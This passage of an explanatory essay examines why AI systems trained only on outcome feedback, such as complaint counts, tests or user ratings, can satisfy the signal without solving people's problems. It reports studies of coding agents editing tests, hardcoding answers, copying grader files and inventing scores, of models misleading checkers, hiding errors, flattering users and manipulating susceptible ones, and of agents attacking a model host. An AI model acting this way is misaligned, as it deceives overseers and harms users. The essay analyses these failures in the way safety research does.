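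The program also can't observe annoyance directly. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random. But the goals in his theorem concern the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without any sign that it has. He points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a program whose only goal is to receive fewer letters, since letters are something it observes. Cifuentes leaves the question of how much of a model such an agent would need to future work.

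The theorem also doesn't show that the agent models the tenant separately from her surroundings. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be good at achieving many goals without having learned which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. If the tenant's impression of the wait and her annoyance always change together, the agent needn't have learned that one produces the other. An earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent does need causal knowledge to adapt when the environment itself changes. That result is closer to what the four-step argument requires, because the usual connections often don't hold in unusual cases.

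The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a model, but it does not show whether the agent uses that information to plan.

### Predicting complaints and caring about their cause

Even if the program ends up with an excellent model of the person, how it uses that model depends on its goal.

In an invented example, Mr Hale waits four minutes for a lift and writes a letter of complaint in nine weeks out of ten. Ms Okoro works higher up, waits eight minutes and minds it more, but she hates making a fuss and writes in one week out of twenty. The program can speed up the lift for only one of them. Helping Mr Hale would leave an expected 0.05 letters a week from the pair, compared with 0.9 if it helped Ms Okoro. A program designed to minimise letters will therefore help Mr Hale. It may have a detailed record of how unhappy Ms Okoro is and how little she likes complaining,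 but it will use that record to predict that she is unlikely to write if left waiting.

With the same person model, a program could choose its action *a* by either of two standards:

- fewest complaints: minimise the expected value of *f*, given *a*;
- smallest gap: minimise the expected value of *g*(*w*, *d*), given *a*.

Under the second standard, Ms Okoro's longer wait counts in favour of helping her, whether or not she writes. (Weighing her gap against Mr Hale's would take some further principle, as it does for human solvers.)

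A successful fraudster also understands a problem without wanting to solve it. He can tell what an elderly widow is worried about and what would reassure her, and he uses this to empty her bank account. So if training on letters did produce a good person model, it would be odd to deny that the program had some notion of a tenant's problem. It would just have no reason to solve the problem when it was easier to get the tenant to stop complaining. The better reply therefore succeeds in part. It gives no example of a system that recognises problems without a person model, but it does show that nobody has to build the model in deliberately. Neither theorem shows that training on complaints will produce such a model.

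### Wanting things that may not exist

Using a person's desire as the standard is harder than it sounds. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth starts from two observations that are hard to combine. People want things to be a certain way, not just to seem so, as Nozick held. But their desires are also about things as they picture them, such as friends, trees and happiness, and some of what they picture may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what a helpful machine should do for this person.

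A machine can't simply adopt a person's picture of the world, because that picture may be wrong and lead to bad predictions. But if the machine uses its own more accurate picture, the person's desire may no longer refer to anything. The *pointers problem* is Wentworth's name for the problem of working out what, if anything, a person's ideas refer to in the world.

The notation *g*(*w*, *d*) obscures this difficulty, because the desired state *d* is in the stakeholder's terms but *w* may not be. A Victorian householder wanted to keep miasma, a poisonous vapour that does not exist, out of her home because she believed it caused cholera. A present-day helper could remove the smell from the drains, which she would have taken for success, or clean the water supply, which would have protected her family. To choose the water, the helper has to know that she wanted the vapour gone to protect her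 family's health. A person model therefore also needs a translation from the person's terms into the system's.

A system can't fully learn what people want from their choices alone, because they choose based on what they think is happening. Wentworth imagines a machine that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world has a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. When the pictures include a news broadcast showing mass graves, he ranks the world low. The machine may infer that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

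The translation is usually easy for problems like slow lifts and damp walls, and language models have an advantage here because they learned from text that people wrote in their own terms. But using the same words doesn't guarantee meaning the same thing, as the managers who all wanted to deliver "on time" found out.

### How well language models track people

Language models can answer the question about Maxi's chocolate, but the story appears in so many textbooks that a right answer proves little. Researchers have had to invent less familiar tests. The three studies described here all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Much more capable models have come out since, so the scores are out of date, but the mistakes are still worth checking for in newer models.

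Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In some of these, a user says he believes something and then asks whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o got 98.2 percent of these questions right when the belief was true, but only 64.4 percent when it was false. This resembles the mistake of the child who points to the green cupboard. The models did much better when the false belief belonged to a third person, so the mistake may also be a side effect of training models to correct people. Either way, it would be a bad mistake to make with a phantom problem. If a frightened tenant says she thinks there is gas in her flat, the solver needs to accept that she thinks so and still check the battery.

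*SimpleToM*, by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), tested whether models use what they can infer about a person. In one of its stories, a shopper picks up a tin of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. GPT-4o was right about 96 percent of the time when asked whether the people in such stories knew the hidden fact, but only about half the time when asked what they would do next. It did far worse when asked whether their behaviour was reasonable. When the researchers put the model's own answer about what the person knew in the prompt and told it to think the question through, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to over 90 percent. GPT-4o evidently had the information but often failed to use it, which the theorem about capable agents also allows.

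Neither study tested whether a model can work out what somebody's problem is. Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*. They gave 280 designers a difficult situation and asked for new ways of seeing the problem. In one situation, the staff of a growing office like to have lunch together but can no longer agree on where to go. Some designers worked alone. Others chatted freely with GPT-4o, had it propose new descriptions of the problem, or used it to go through a nine-step method that includes listing the stakeholders and their points of view. Fifteen designers who had done well on a quiz about reframing then rated the results without knowing how each was produced.

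On average, the descriptions were no more novel or useful when designers had used GPT-4o. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but could have missed a small one. Of the 218 people who used the model, 93 said they had trouble building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't new. One complained that "it just can't really grasp the 'why' of it all" and doubted it would ever have realized that people wanted lunch to stay casual.

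That participant's remark describes the lack of a person model, but the experiment wasn't designed to test for one. A system could represent the staff's wishes accurately and still suggest dull ideas, or it could suggest an original idea that none of them would like. The raters judged each description's usefulness against the written problem. Shin and colleagues had invented the office, so there were no real staff to ask what they wanted from lunch.

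## What feedback on outcomes alone cannot tell apart

If a program learns only from a count of complaints, any reason it has to help the tenants of Brontosaurus Tower must come from that count, however well it models them.

### The argument

Let *a* and *b* be two courses of action open to the program, and let *R*(*f*) be the reward it earns when it receives the feedback signal *f*. Suppose *a* and *b* lead to each possible signal with the same probability. Their expected rewards are then equal:

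E[*R*(*f*) | *a*] = E[*R*(*f*) | *b*].

Training by reward favours one course over another only if it earns more. Courses *a* and *b* have the same expected reward, so training does not favour either, however differently they affect the tenants. If the program's score also includes a penalty *c* for the money, time or steps a course uses, its score for *a* is E[*R*(*f*) | *a*] − *c*(*a*). The expected rewards cancel when we compare the two scores, so the course with the smaller penalty scores higher.

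A more capable program doesn't escape this. It is just more likely to find the cheapest course.

Machine-learning researchers have found a related difficulty in systems that only make predictions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how one training procedure can produce many predictors that do equally well in testing but behave very differently in use. Its examples include medical imaging, where the difference could seriously affect a patient.

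### Four ways to get from 100 complaints to 20

Suppose, with invented figures, that the landlord puts a program in charge of the tower for a year. Tenants complain about the lifts through an online form 100 times a week, and the program has four options, each of which would cut this to 20. It can install new motors, hang mirrors, run a campaign to persuade tenants that slow mornings are good for them, or move the form to a page that few of them will find. The program earns £200 for each complaint below 100 a week, or £832,000 over the year, and pays its own expenses.

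| Course | Cost | Score for the year | Wait by the stopwatch | Wait as tenants judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New motors | £600,000 | £232,000 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Persuasion campaign | £30,000 | £802,000 | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mirrors | £8,000 | £824,000 | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Hidden form | £200 | £831,800 | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |

The program hides the form. If it ignored costs, all four courses of action would score the same, and it might settle on whichever it tried first.

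The result doesn't depend on an exact tie. If the motors ended every complaint instead of four in five, they would score £440,000, still only a little over half the hidden form's score. The landlord could change the program's choice by paying more than about £577 a complaint, but only if the motors leave fewer complaints than the hidden form. If both leave 20, no price per complaint would make the program choose the motors.

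The figure of 20 complaints a week doesn't show why the wait was bad. If the tenants were bored, the mirrors are the best buy on the list, but if they were late for meetings, only the motors help. The figure also doesn't show who minded, since 20 complaints could come from 20 people or from one, and Ms Okoro, who hates making a fuss, may never have used the form. It doesn't show whether reality, perception or desire changed, or only the signal. It also doesn't show whether the tenants would accept the method. Most would probably forgive the landlord for the mirrors if they learned why he had bought them, but not for hiding the form.

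### Adding a stopwatch

The landlord now installs a sensor that times each wait from when the button is pressed until the doors open. He pays the program only if the average wait is two minutes or less. Of the four courses, only the motors meet this condition, so the program buys them.

That is the right choice if the tenants were late for meetings. If they were bored, the landlord has spent £592,000 more than he needed to. He rejected both the mirrors and the hidden form because the stopwatch showed a four-minute wait with each. Asking tenants how long they think they waited would tell those two apart, but the mirrors do as well as the motors on that measure, so he could wrongly choose mirrors if people are late.

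The stopwatch also gives the program a reason to look for a fifth course. It can make the lifts stop at more floors on the way up, so they answer calls sooner. The doors then open within two minutes, but the whole journey takes longer. The program can also hide the form. If that still keeps complaints to 20, the program passes both measurements for £200. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that trained models made a similar shift, moving to cheating that researchers couldn't detect when the cheating they could detect was penalised.

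Whether the landlord can find a set of measurements that never goes wrong depends on which policies the program can choose from. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues called a substitute for the true goal "hackable" if some switch from one policy to another raises the substitute and lowers the true goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two of their theorems, one with a correction. If the program has a finite list of policies, then under a mild condition a useful unhackable substitute exists. If the program can vary its behaviour freely, the only unhackable substitutes are those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does and those that rank them all as equal. The landlord may therefore find a good measure for four courses of action, but a program that runs a whole building has many more.

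### Tests, reports now and reports later

A stopwatch reading is a *test of the world*. Mirrors and slow clocks don't affect it, and it is easy to repeat. But somebody had to decide in advance that two minutes was the figure that mattered, and the test will keep using that figure even if the tenants come to care about something else.

A complaint or a rating is a *report now*. It reflects what the person perceives and wants, so it can reveal boredom, which the stopwatch doesn't measure. But it can't distinguish reassurance from deception, because a tenant may say the wait was fine whether the lobby clock is accurate or slow.

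A *report later* gives people time to discover the facts. By the end of the year, the tenant with the slow clock may have missed enough meetings to work out what was wrong. If the program's reward depended on whether tenants renewed their leases, hiding the form might be a poor choice. But a later report comes from a person whose desires may have changed. The tenants whom the campaign converted will say they are happy, as Alice did with her fast food, and those who moved out won't be there to answer. The program will also have done thousands of other things during the year, so it is hard to tell which of them led to the answer.

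All three judge a course by its results. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* calls this output-focused verification and contrasts it with process-focused verification, which examines how a system produced its output. For example, someone who watched the program move the complaints form would not need to wait for the count.

### An agent that writes its own observations

Hiding the form is a crude way for a program to control its own feedback. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered an agent that could control its feedback perfectly. Everything the agent observes first passes through a *delusion box*, which can alter the observations. At each step, the agent chooses a program for the box and an action in the outside world. If the agent seeks reward, and the reward is part of what it observes, it will set the box to deliver the maximum reward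 of 1 forever.

The agent needn't be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to this, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box earns more than *P* × 1 on average, because the box pays 1 if it is there. Leaving it alone earns less than *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, which generously assumes that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

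*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will do so by the time it is two-thirds sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. An agent with a goal defined by its observations can write the observations that satisfy it, and an agent that tries to predict its observations can make them perfectly predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge is the exception, because it learns nothing from a sequence it wrote itself. But it wouldn't be much use to the tenants, because it might study the lifts without trying to speed them up.

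These are idealised planners with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" and "arguments", not theorems. The reward-seeking agent has to alter only the reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else, which matters for any system that learns from reward. The agent could have a perfect record of how long the tenants waited and still leave the lifts as they were.

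A grader has the same weakness if an agent cares only about the grader's verdict. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* gives the example of an agent that cares about how many diamonds an extremely clever person thinks its plan will produce, not about the diamonds themselves.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should judge the state of the world by its model of the environment. An agent that wanted a short wait would then gain nothing from a false reading, because its model would show that the reading was false. This requires an accurate model, but so does nearly everything else an agent does, and a wrong model can cause more urgent problems than false rewards. The pointers problem is a harder obstacle, and counting complaints does not help solve it.

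### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Most systems can't rewrite their observations, but the people who rate them often don't see much of what the systems did. A ChatGPT user can give an answer a thumbs-up without having seen the web pages it came from. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains how such ratings can lead to deception, and *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) gives the same explanation for deception in more recent systems.

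In the training method they study, evaluators compare two runs of a system and choose the better one. An algorithm infers from many such choices how much each run is worth, and then trains the system to produce runs with a high value. If the evaluators see everything and tend to choose the better run, in a way the algorithm models correctly, the inferred values differ from the true ones by at most a constant. If they see only a log of each run, the algorithm learns what the run seems to be worth to someone who has read the log. For any policy, on average,

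apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

Suppose the policy that looks best to the evaluators is not the best policy. Then they must either overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy makes things look better than they are. They call the second *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real value to make a good impression. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

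One small example shows both failures. An assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure takes away 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way takes away 6. An evaluator who reads a log with no message about CUDA can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

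The table gives each policy's true value, followed by its apparent value. In the middle column, the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees no message puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50 percent. In the right-hand column, it works one time in ten, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90 percent.

| Policy | Easy installation, trusting evaluator | Hard installation, suspicious evaluator |
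|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1, looks like −2 | 1, looks like −4.4 |
| Try, and log any error | 3.5, looks like 3.5 | −2.5, looks like −2.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3, looks like 4.5 | −3.4, looks like −2.9 |

In simulations by Lang and colleagues, the assistant learns to hide errors when the evaluator is trusting. When the evaluator is suspicious, stopping looks so much like a cover-up that the assistant learns to make a visible but hopeless attempt instead, and loses 3.5 points by doing so.

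A more suspicious evaluator would correct the first mistake, because honest logging looks best once the suspicion passes five in six. In the second case, stopping never looks best, however suspicious the evaluator is. The assistant hides its errors when the suspicion is below five in six and makes the attempt openly when it is above.

Lang and colleagues then gave the algorithm a correct model of what the evaluator believes on reading each log. This led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two. The algorithm can therefore assign a high value to success with the messages suppressed. Modeling what people believe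 helps, but it can't recover a preference that their choices don't reveal.

### Why a longer record doesn't help

Even a year of detailed records might not reveal the program's mistake to the landlord. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that such a mistake can stay hidden when a system is trained using an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Their result holds even if the training record includes every question, answer and verdict, along with the system's internal numbers.

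The same checker can give the same verdicts in two worlds, even if every answer it accepts is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training then runs the same way in both worlds and leaves the same record. A monitor that reads only this record will raise the alarm as often in the first world, where nothing is wrong, as in the second.

People can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones, so no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking correct ones. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) proves a similar result for reward scores: a given spread of scores could come from a system that never games its reward or from one that always does.

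*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives the example of a robot that receives a high reward for standing in the shower. The robot might suspect an error and bake cakes instead, but if any reward could be false, the reward for cakes could be the false one. Without some assumption about how rewards go wrong, no strategy is better than any other.

These proofs assume that nobody brings in other knowledge. An engineer who reads the year's records knows what a complaints form is for, and would probably be suspicious to see that the program had moved it. Moya and colleagues likewise tell the cases apart by having someone check a sample of the accepted answers.

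### What the system brings to its training

The argument is about what the signal rewards, but what a system learns also depends on how it behaves at the start. A program can't be rewarded for hiding the form if it never tries to. If its designers first trained it on the work of good building managers, it may try the motors or the mirrors long before anything else, and a steady reward may then keep it using them.

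Moya and colleagues used a simple simulated learner to test how the starting point affects training. When 10 percent of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, training raised both the reward and the share of correct answers. At 30 percent, the share of correct answers rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. They then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each question included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. Before this training, the model had learned from equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints. By the end, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

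A model can improve after training even when the feedback carries no information, so a good result may have little to do with the feedback. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, rewarding the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random improved its score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards. Two other families of models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think a technical feature of the training strengthened a useful habit the model already had. Others suspect that the model had seen the test before, because it could reconstruct over half of the problems from their first 60 percent. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of another model trained on the same answers with the same random rewards but got different results.

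Earlier learning is an uncertain protection, though. *Checking the Checkers* also notes that a system can't exploit a trick it is too weak to produce. That protects the tenants only from a simple program, because a capable one can find more ways to make a complaints form go missing.

Skill can also make the honest course pay better. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a computer program is correct. A model that answers "buggy" has to give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm it. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", so the reward pays a fixed amount *b* for it even when the program has a bug. On a program with a bug, the honest answer pays *r* if the model's input works, which happens with probability *p*. Honesty therefore pays better when

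*p* × *r* > *b*.

Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on code, logic problems and school mathematics. No model ended up bluffing nearly all the time in runs that started above the line. Some runs that started slightly below it recovered, because the models' honest attempts succeeded more often with practice. But when *r* was high enough to make *p* × *r* three times *b*, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

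### When the test is nearly everything

For some tasks, passing the test is almost all that anyone wants. If a program has to put a list of names in alphabetical order, a checker can confirm that the order is right and no name is missing. Similarly, in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic problems, a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and it can support either answer with a checkable certificate. When only valid certificates received a reward, the models gave the honest answer between 90 and 99.5 percent of the time on problems where the statement didn't follow.

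The signal in such a task, like a complaint count, doesn't contain the reason for it. It works because the designers could write down and check nearly everything they wanted. Whether they left something out depends on what the person using the result wants. An engineer who needs to know that a lift controller will never open the doors between floors may be satisfied with a thousand-page computer-checked proof, but a mathematician who wants to understand why a theorem is true may read the same kind of proof and still not understand why.

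## What AI systems trained on outcome feedback have done

Developers now often use tests for ordinary software as a source of reward, though these tests check much less of what people want than the certificates in those logic problems do. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), training language models on tasks that a program can grade became standard after the model DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2025.

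To learn whether this training causes a model to game its tests, a researcher has to train the same model with different feedback and compare the results. Testing a finished commercial model isn't enough, because it has also learned from human writing, examples of good answers and people's ratings, any of which could have shaped its behavior. *From Rebound to Remedy* uses two small models from late 2024, since a newer one might already have habits from earlier training by reward. Most of the evidence about coding, however, comes from finished models.

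### Tests passed, work not done

A program can legitimately pass its tests and still not be what anyone wanted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 changes written by AI systems. The changes were meant to fix faults from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real software problems. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

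The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so METR adjusted its results for their strictness. After that adjustment, they would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to not fixing the fault at all. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the objections. It did not test whether training on outcomes had caused the problems the maintainers objected to.

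Software projects can accept changes that don't fix the problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted fixes that coding agents had written for slow software. When measured, 18 delivered the improvement, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked. The measurements don't show whether the cause was the agents' training, hasty reviewing or the difficulty of the work.

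In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) looked for cheating by changing the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. Where the correct answer was 2, for instance, a test might require 3. The prompt told each model to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by disobeying the prompt.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test required a wrong answer, but only 2.9 percent of short programming puzzles with a similar wrong test. To pass, some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the answer it required.

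The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. In a version of the puzzles with tests that contradicted each other, it cheated 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt, but only 1 percent of the time when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. On the SWE-bench version, letting GPT-5 hand the task back to a person cut its cheating rate from 54 percent to 9 percent, though this helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 could evidently do what the user wanted once the prompt spelled it out. Zhong and colleagues compared prompts rather than training methods, so their results don't show where the tendency to cheat came from.

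Most real tasks have an honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on such tasks, including searching logs and rebuilding damaged files, with shortcuts available. The models took a shortcut in 0 to 13.9 percent of cases.

These shortcuts differ in whether they give the user what they wanted. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log. It came across a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them. The answers were correct, so a user who only wanted the entries would have been satisfied, but someone testing o3's ability would have learned nothing about it. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It made up plausible scores for the report and submitted an empty file as the model. The submission passed the automatic checks but would have given the user neither a model nor real scores.

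*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 larger tasks, including building a database and an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the task, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. On the largest tasks, the worst programs passed every visible test but none of the hidden ones. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs as its compiler.

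Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. But a programmer who built each feature properly and then made a mistake joining them would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Such mistakes may be why weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, even though more capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*.

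The agents in *SpecBench* also used the visible tests to improve their drafts, but more rounds of this feedback did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Zhao and colleagues did not vary how the models had been trained, so they haven't shown that training caused the gap.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested newer models on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, running each model three times per task. Each task asked for a change that the project's programmers had since made. Gui removed the later versions and cut off internet access, but nearly every model still searched for the finished change, first in the project's history and then elsewhere on the computer. The models usually began searching after an honest attempt had stalled, and they rarely searched on easy problems.

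Some of these searches may have been legitimate. Gui puts listing the installed libraries in the most serious category, but one task was to repair how a program links to a library, and an honest programmer might well check what is installed first. Gui believes the models learned to search this way during training, in environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but the study includes no comparison with models trained without such leaks.

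During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed motivated mainly by finding out how the automatic scorer worked rather than by stealing the answers. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training.

### Whether training taught the coding models to cheat

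Two of the models Thaman tested, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, allow a nearly fair comparison because they share a design and the same early training on text. V3 then learned mainly from examples, and R1-Zero learned by reward. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. Based on the sample sizes Thaman gives, that is one or two shortcuts for V3 and about 38 for R1-Zero, out of roughly 275 scored results each.

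A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two models differ in everything that happened after the early training, so Thaman treats the result as a strong association and doesn't claim to have isolated reward as the cause. Models from other companies show a similar pattern, but it is harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9 percent, and o3, which relies much more on training by reward, had 11.8 percent, but the two also differ in age and ability.

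In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to cheat while being trained in a simple artificial environment. The researchers then gave them more realistic programming problems, each with up to three visible tests and the rest hidden. Cheating increased in every model. In the worst model, it accounted for 41 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Unlike *SpecBench*, the study used a separate monitor to distinguish cheating from ordinary mistakes.

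This is better evidence that training can teach a model to cheat and that the cheating carries over to new tasks. But the training included fine-tuning as well as reward, so the reward may not explain the whole increase.

### Wrong answers that people approve

In the coding studies, the feedback comes from a program. When it comes from people, a system can also earn a reward by changing what they perceive. The clearest experiment on this is now two years old. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two kinds of task and then asked people to check the work. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is training by reward where the reward is based on people's judgements.)

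In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. A second model, trained to imitate human judgements, provided the reward. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed in a pilot study that people check programs with a few simple tests.

In the main study, 35 people had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. The checkers saw work from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

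| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Share of all judgements that were mistaken | Share of wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | from 42.9% to 58.5% | from 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | from 40.8% to 48.2% | from 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | from 31.3% to 45.7% | from 29.6% to 47.9% |

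The work barely became more accurate with training. Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and some cited invented statistics that the checkers found convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests they wrote themselves, which the programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on each program written after the training, so they hadn't become careless.

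For comparison, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for being right. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem came from rewarding answers that looked right to people or passed a couple of easy tests, rather than from training by reward itself. The main doubt is how far the result extends to larger models and to checkers with more time or expertise.

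More recent work supports the conclusion about the cause, though not the one about the effect on people. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models that can read images, using several rewards. In one experiment, a model answered questions about charts and earned reward only for formatting its answers correctly. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the starting level, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. When the reward also depended on the answer, accuracy rose more than four times as much for each unit of reward gained.

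### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

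This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment", and the same update changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. To show that the ratings were the cause, the company would need to repeat the training without them and keep everything else the same. Its account doesn't describe such a test.

OpenAI's checks before the release had much the same weakness as the new reward. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the blogger Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

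### Flattery in a quarrel

Flattery does little harm to a user who enjoys it and recognises it as flattery, but it does more if it changes how people see their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants got advice about a conflict from either a flattering model or one that didn't flatter them.

The people who talked to the flattering model were less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the model was less likely to mention the other person or how that person might see things. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

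The experiments show how flattery affects people, but not that training on ratings produces it. They also show that ratings would be a poor safeguard against flattery. If a developer used them as a reward, the flattering model would score higher, and the other person in the quarrel, who might still be waiting for an apology, wouldn't be among the raters.

### Users who are easy to influence

A system might also get good ratings by changing what people want or how they judge things. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested whether training on ratings from simulated users leads to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

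Some invented ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, illustrate why this pays.

| How the model behaves | Rating from ordinary users (98%) | Rating from susceptible users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.800 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.118 |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.804 |

The third way of behaving scores highest by a small margin. A developer who looked at the average would see almost no change, and one who tried the model would probably get the honest version.

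Because Williams and Carroll trained the models themselves, they could show that training on this kind of feedback can produce manipulation. But they used simulated users and couldn't show how often real users respond the same way. OpenAI had real users when it added a reward based on thumbs-up ratings a few months later, but the cause of its model's behavior was less certain.

The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?*, is more recent. It searched 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could leave users with less control over their own beliefs, values or actions. In some, the chatbot emphatically agreed with people who thought they were being persecuted or had a grand destiny. In others, it passed a firm moral judgement on someone the user knew, or wrote whole personal messages that the user seemed to send unchanged.

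Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. They were much more common in conversations about relationships or lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, and these conversations became more common over time.

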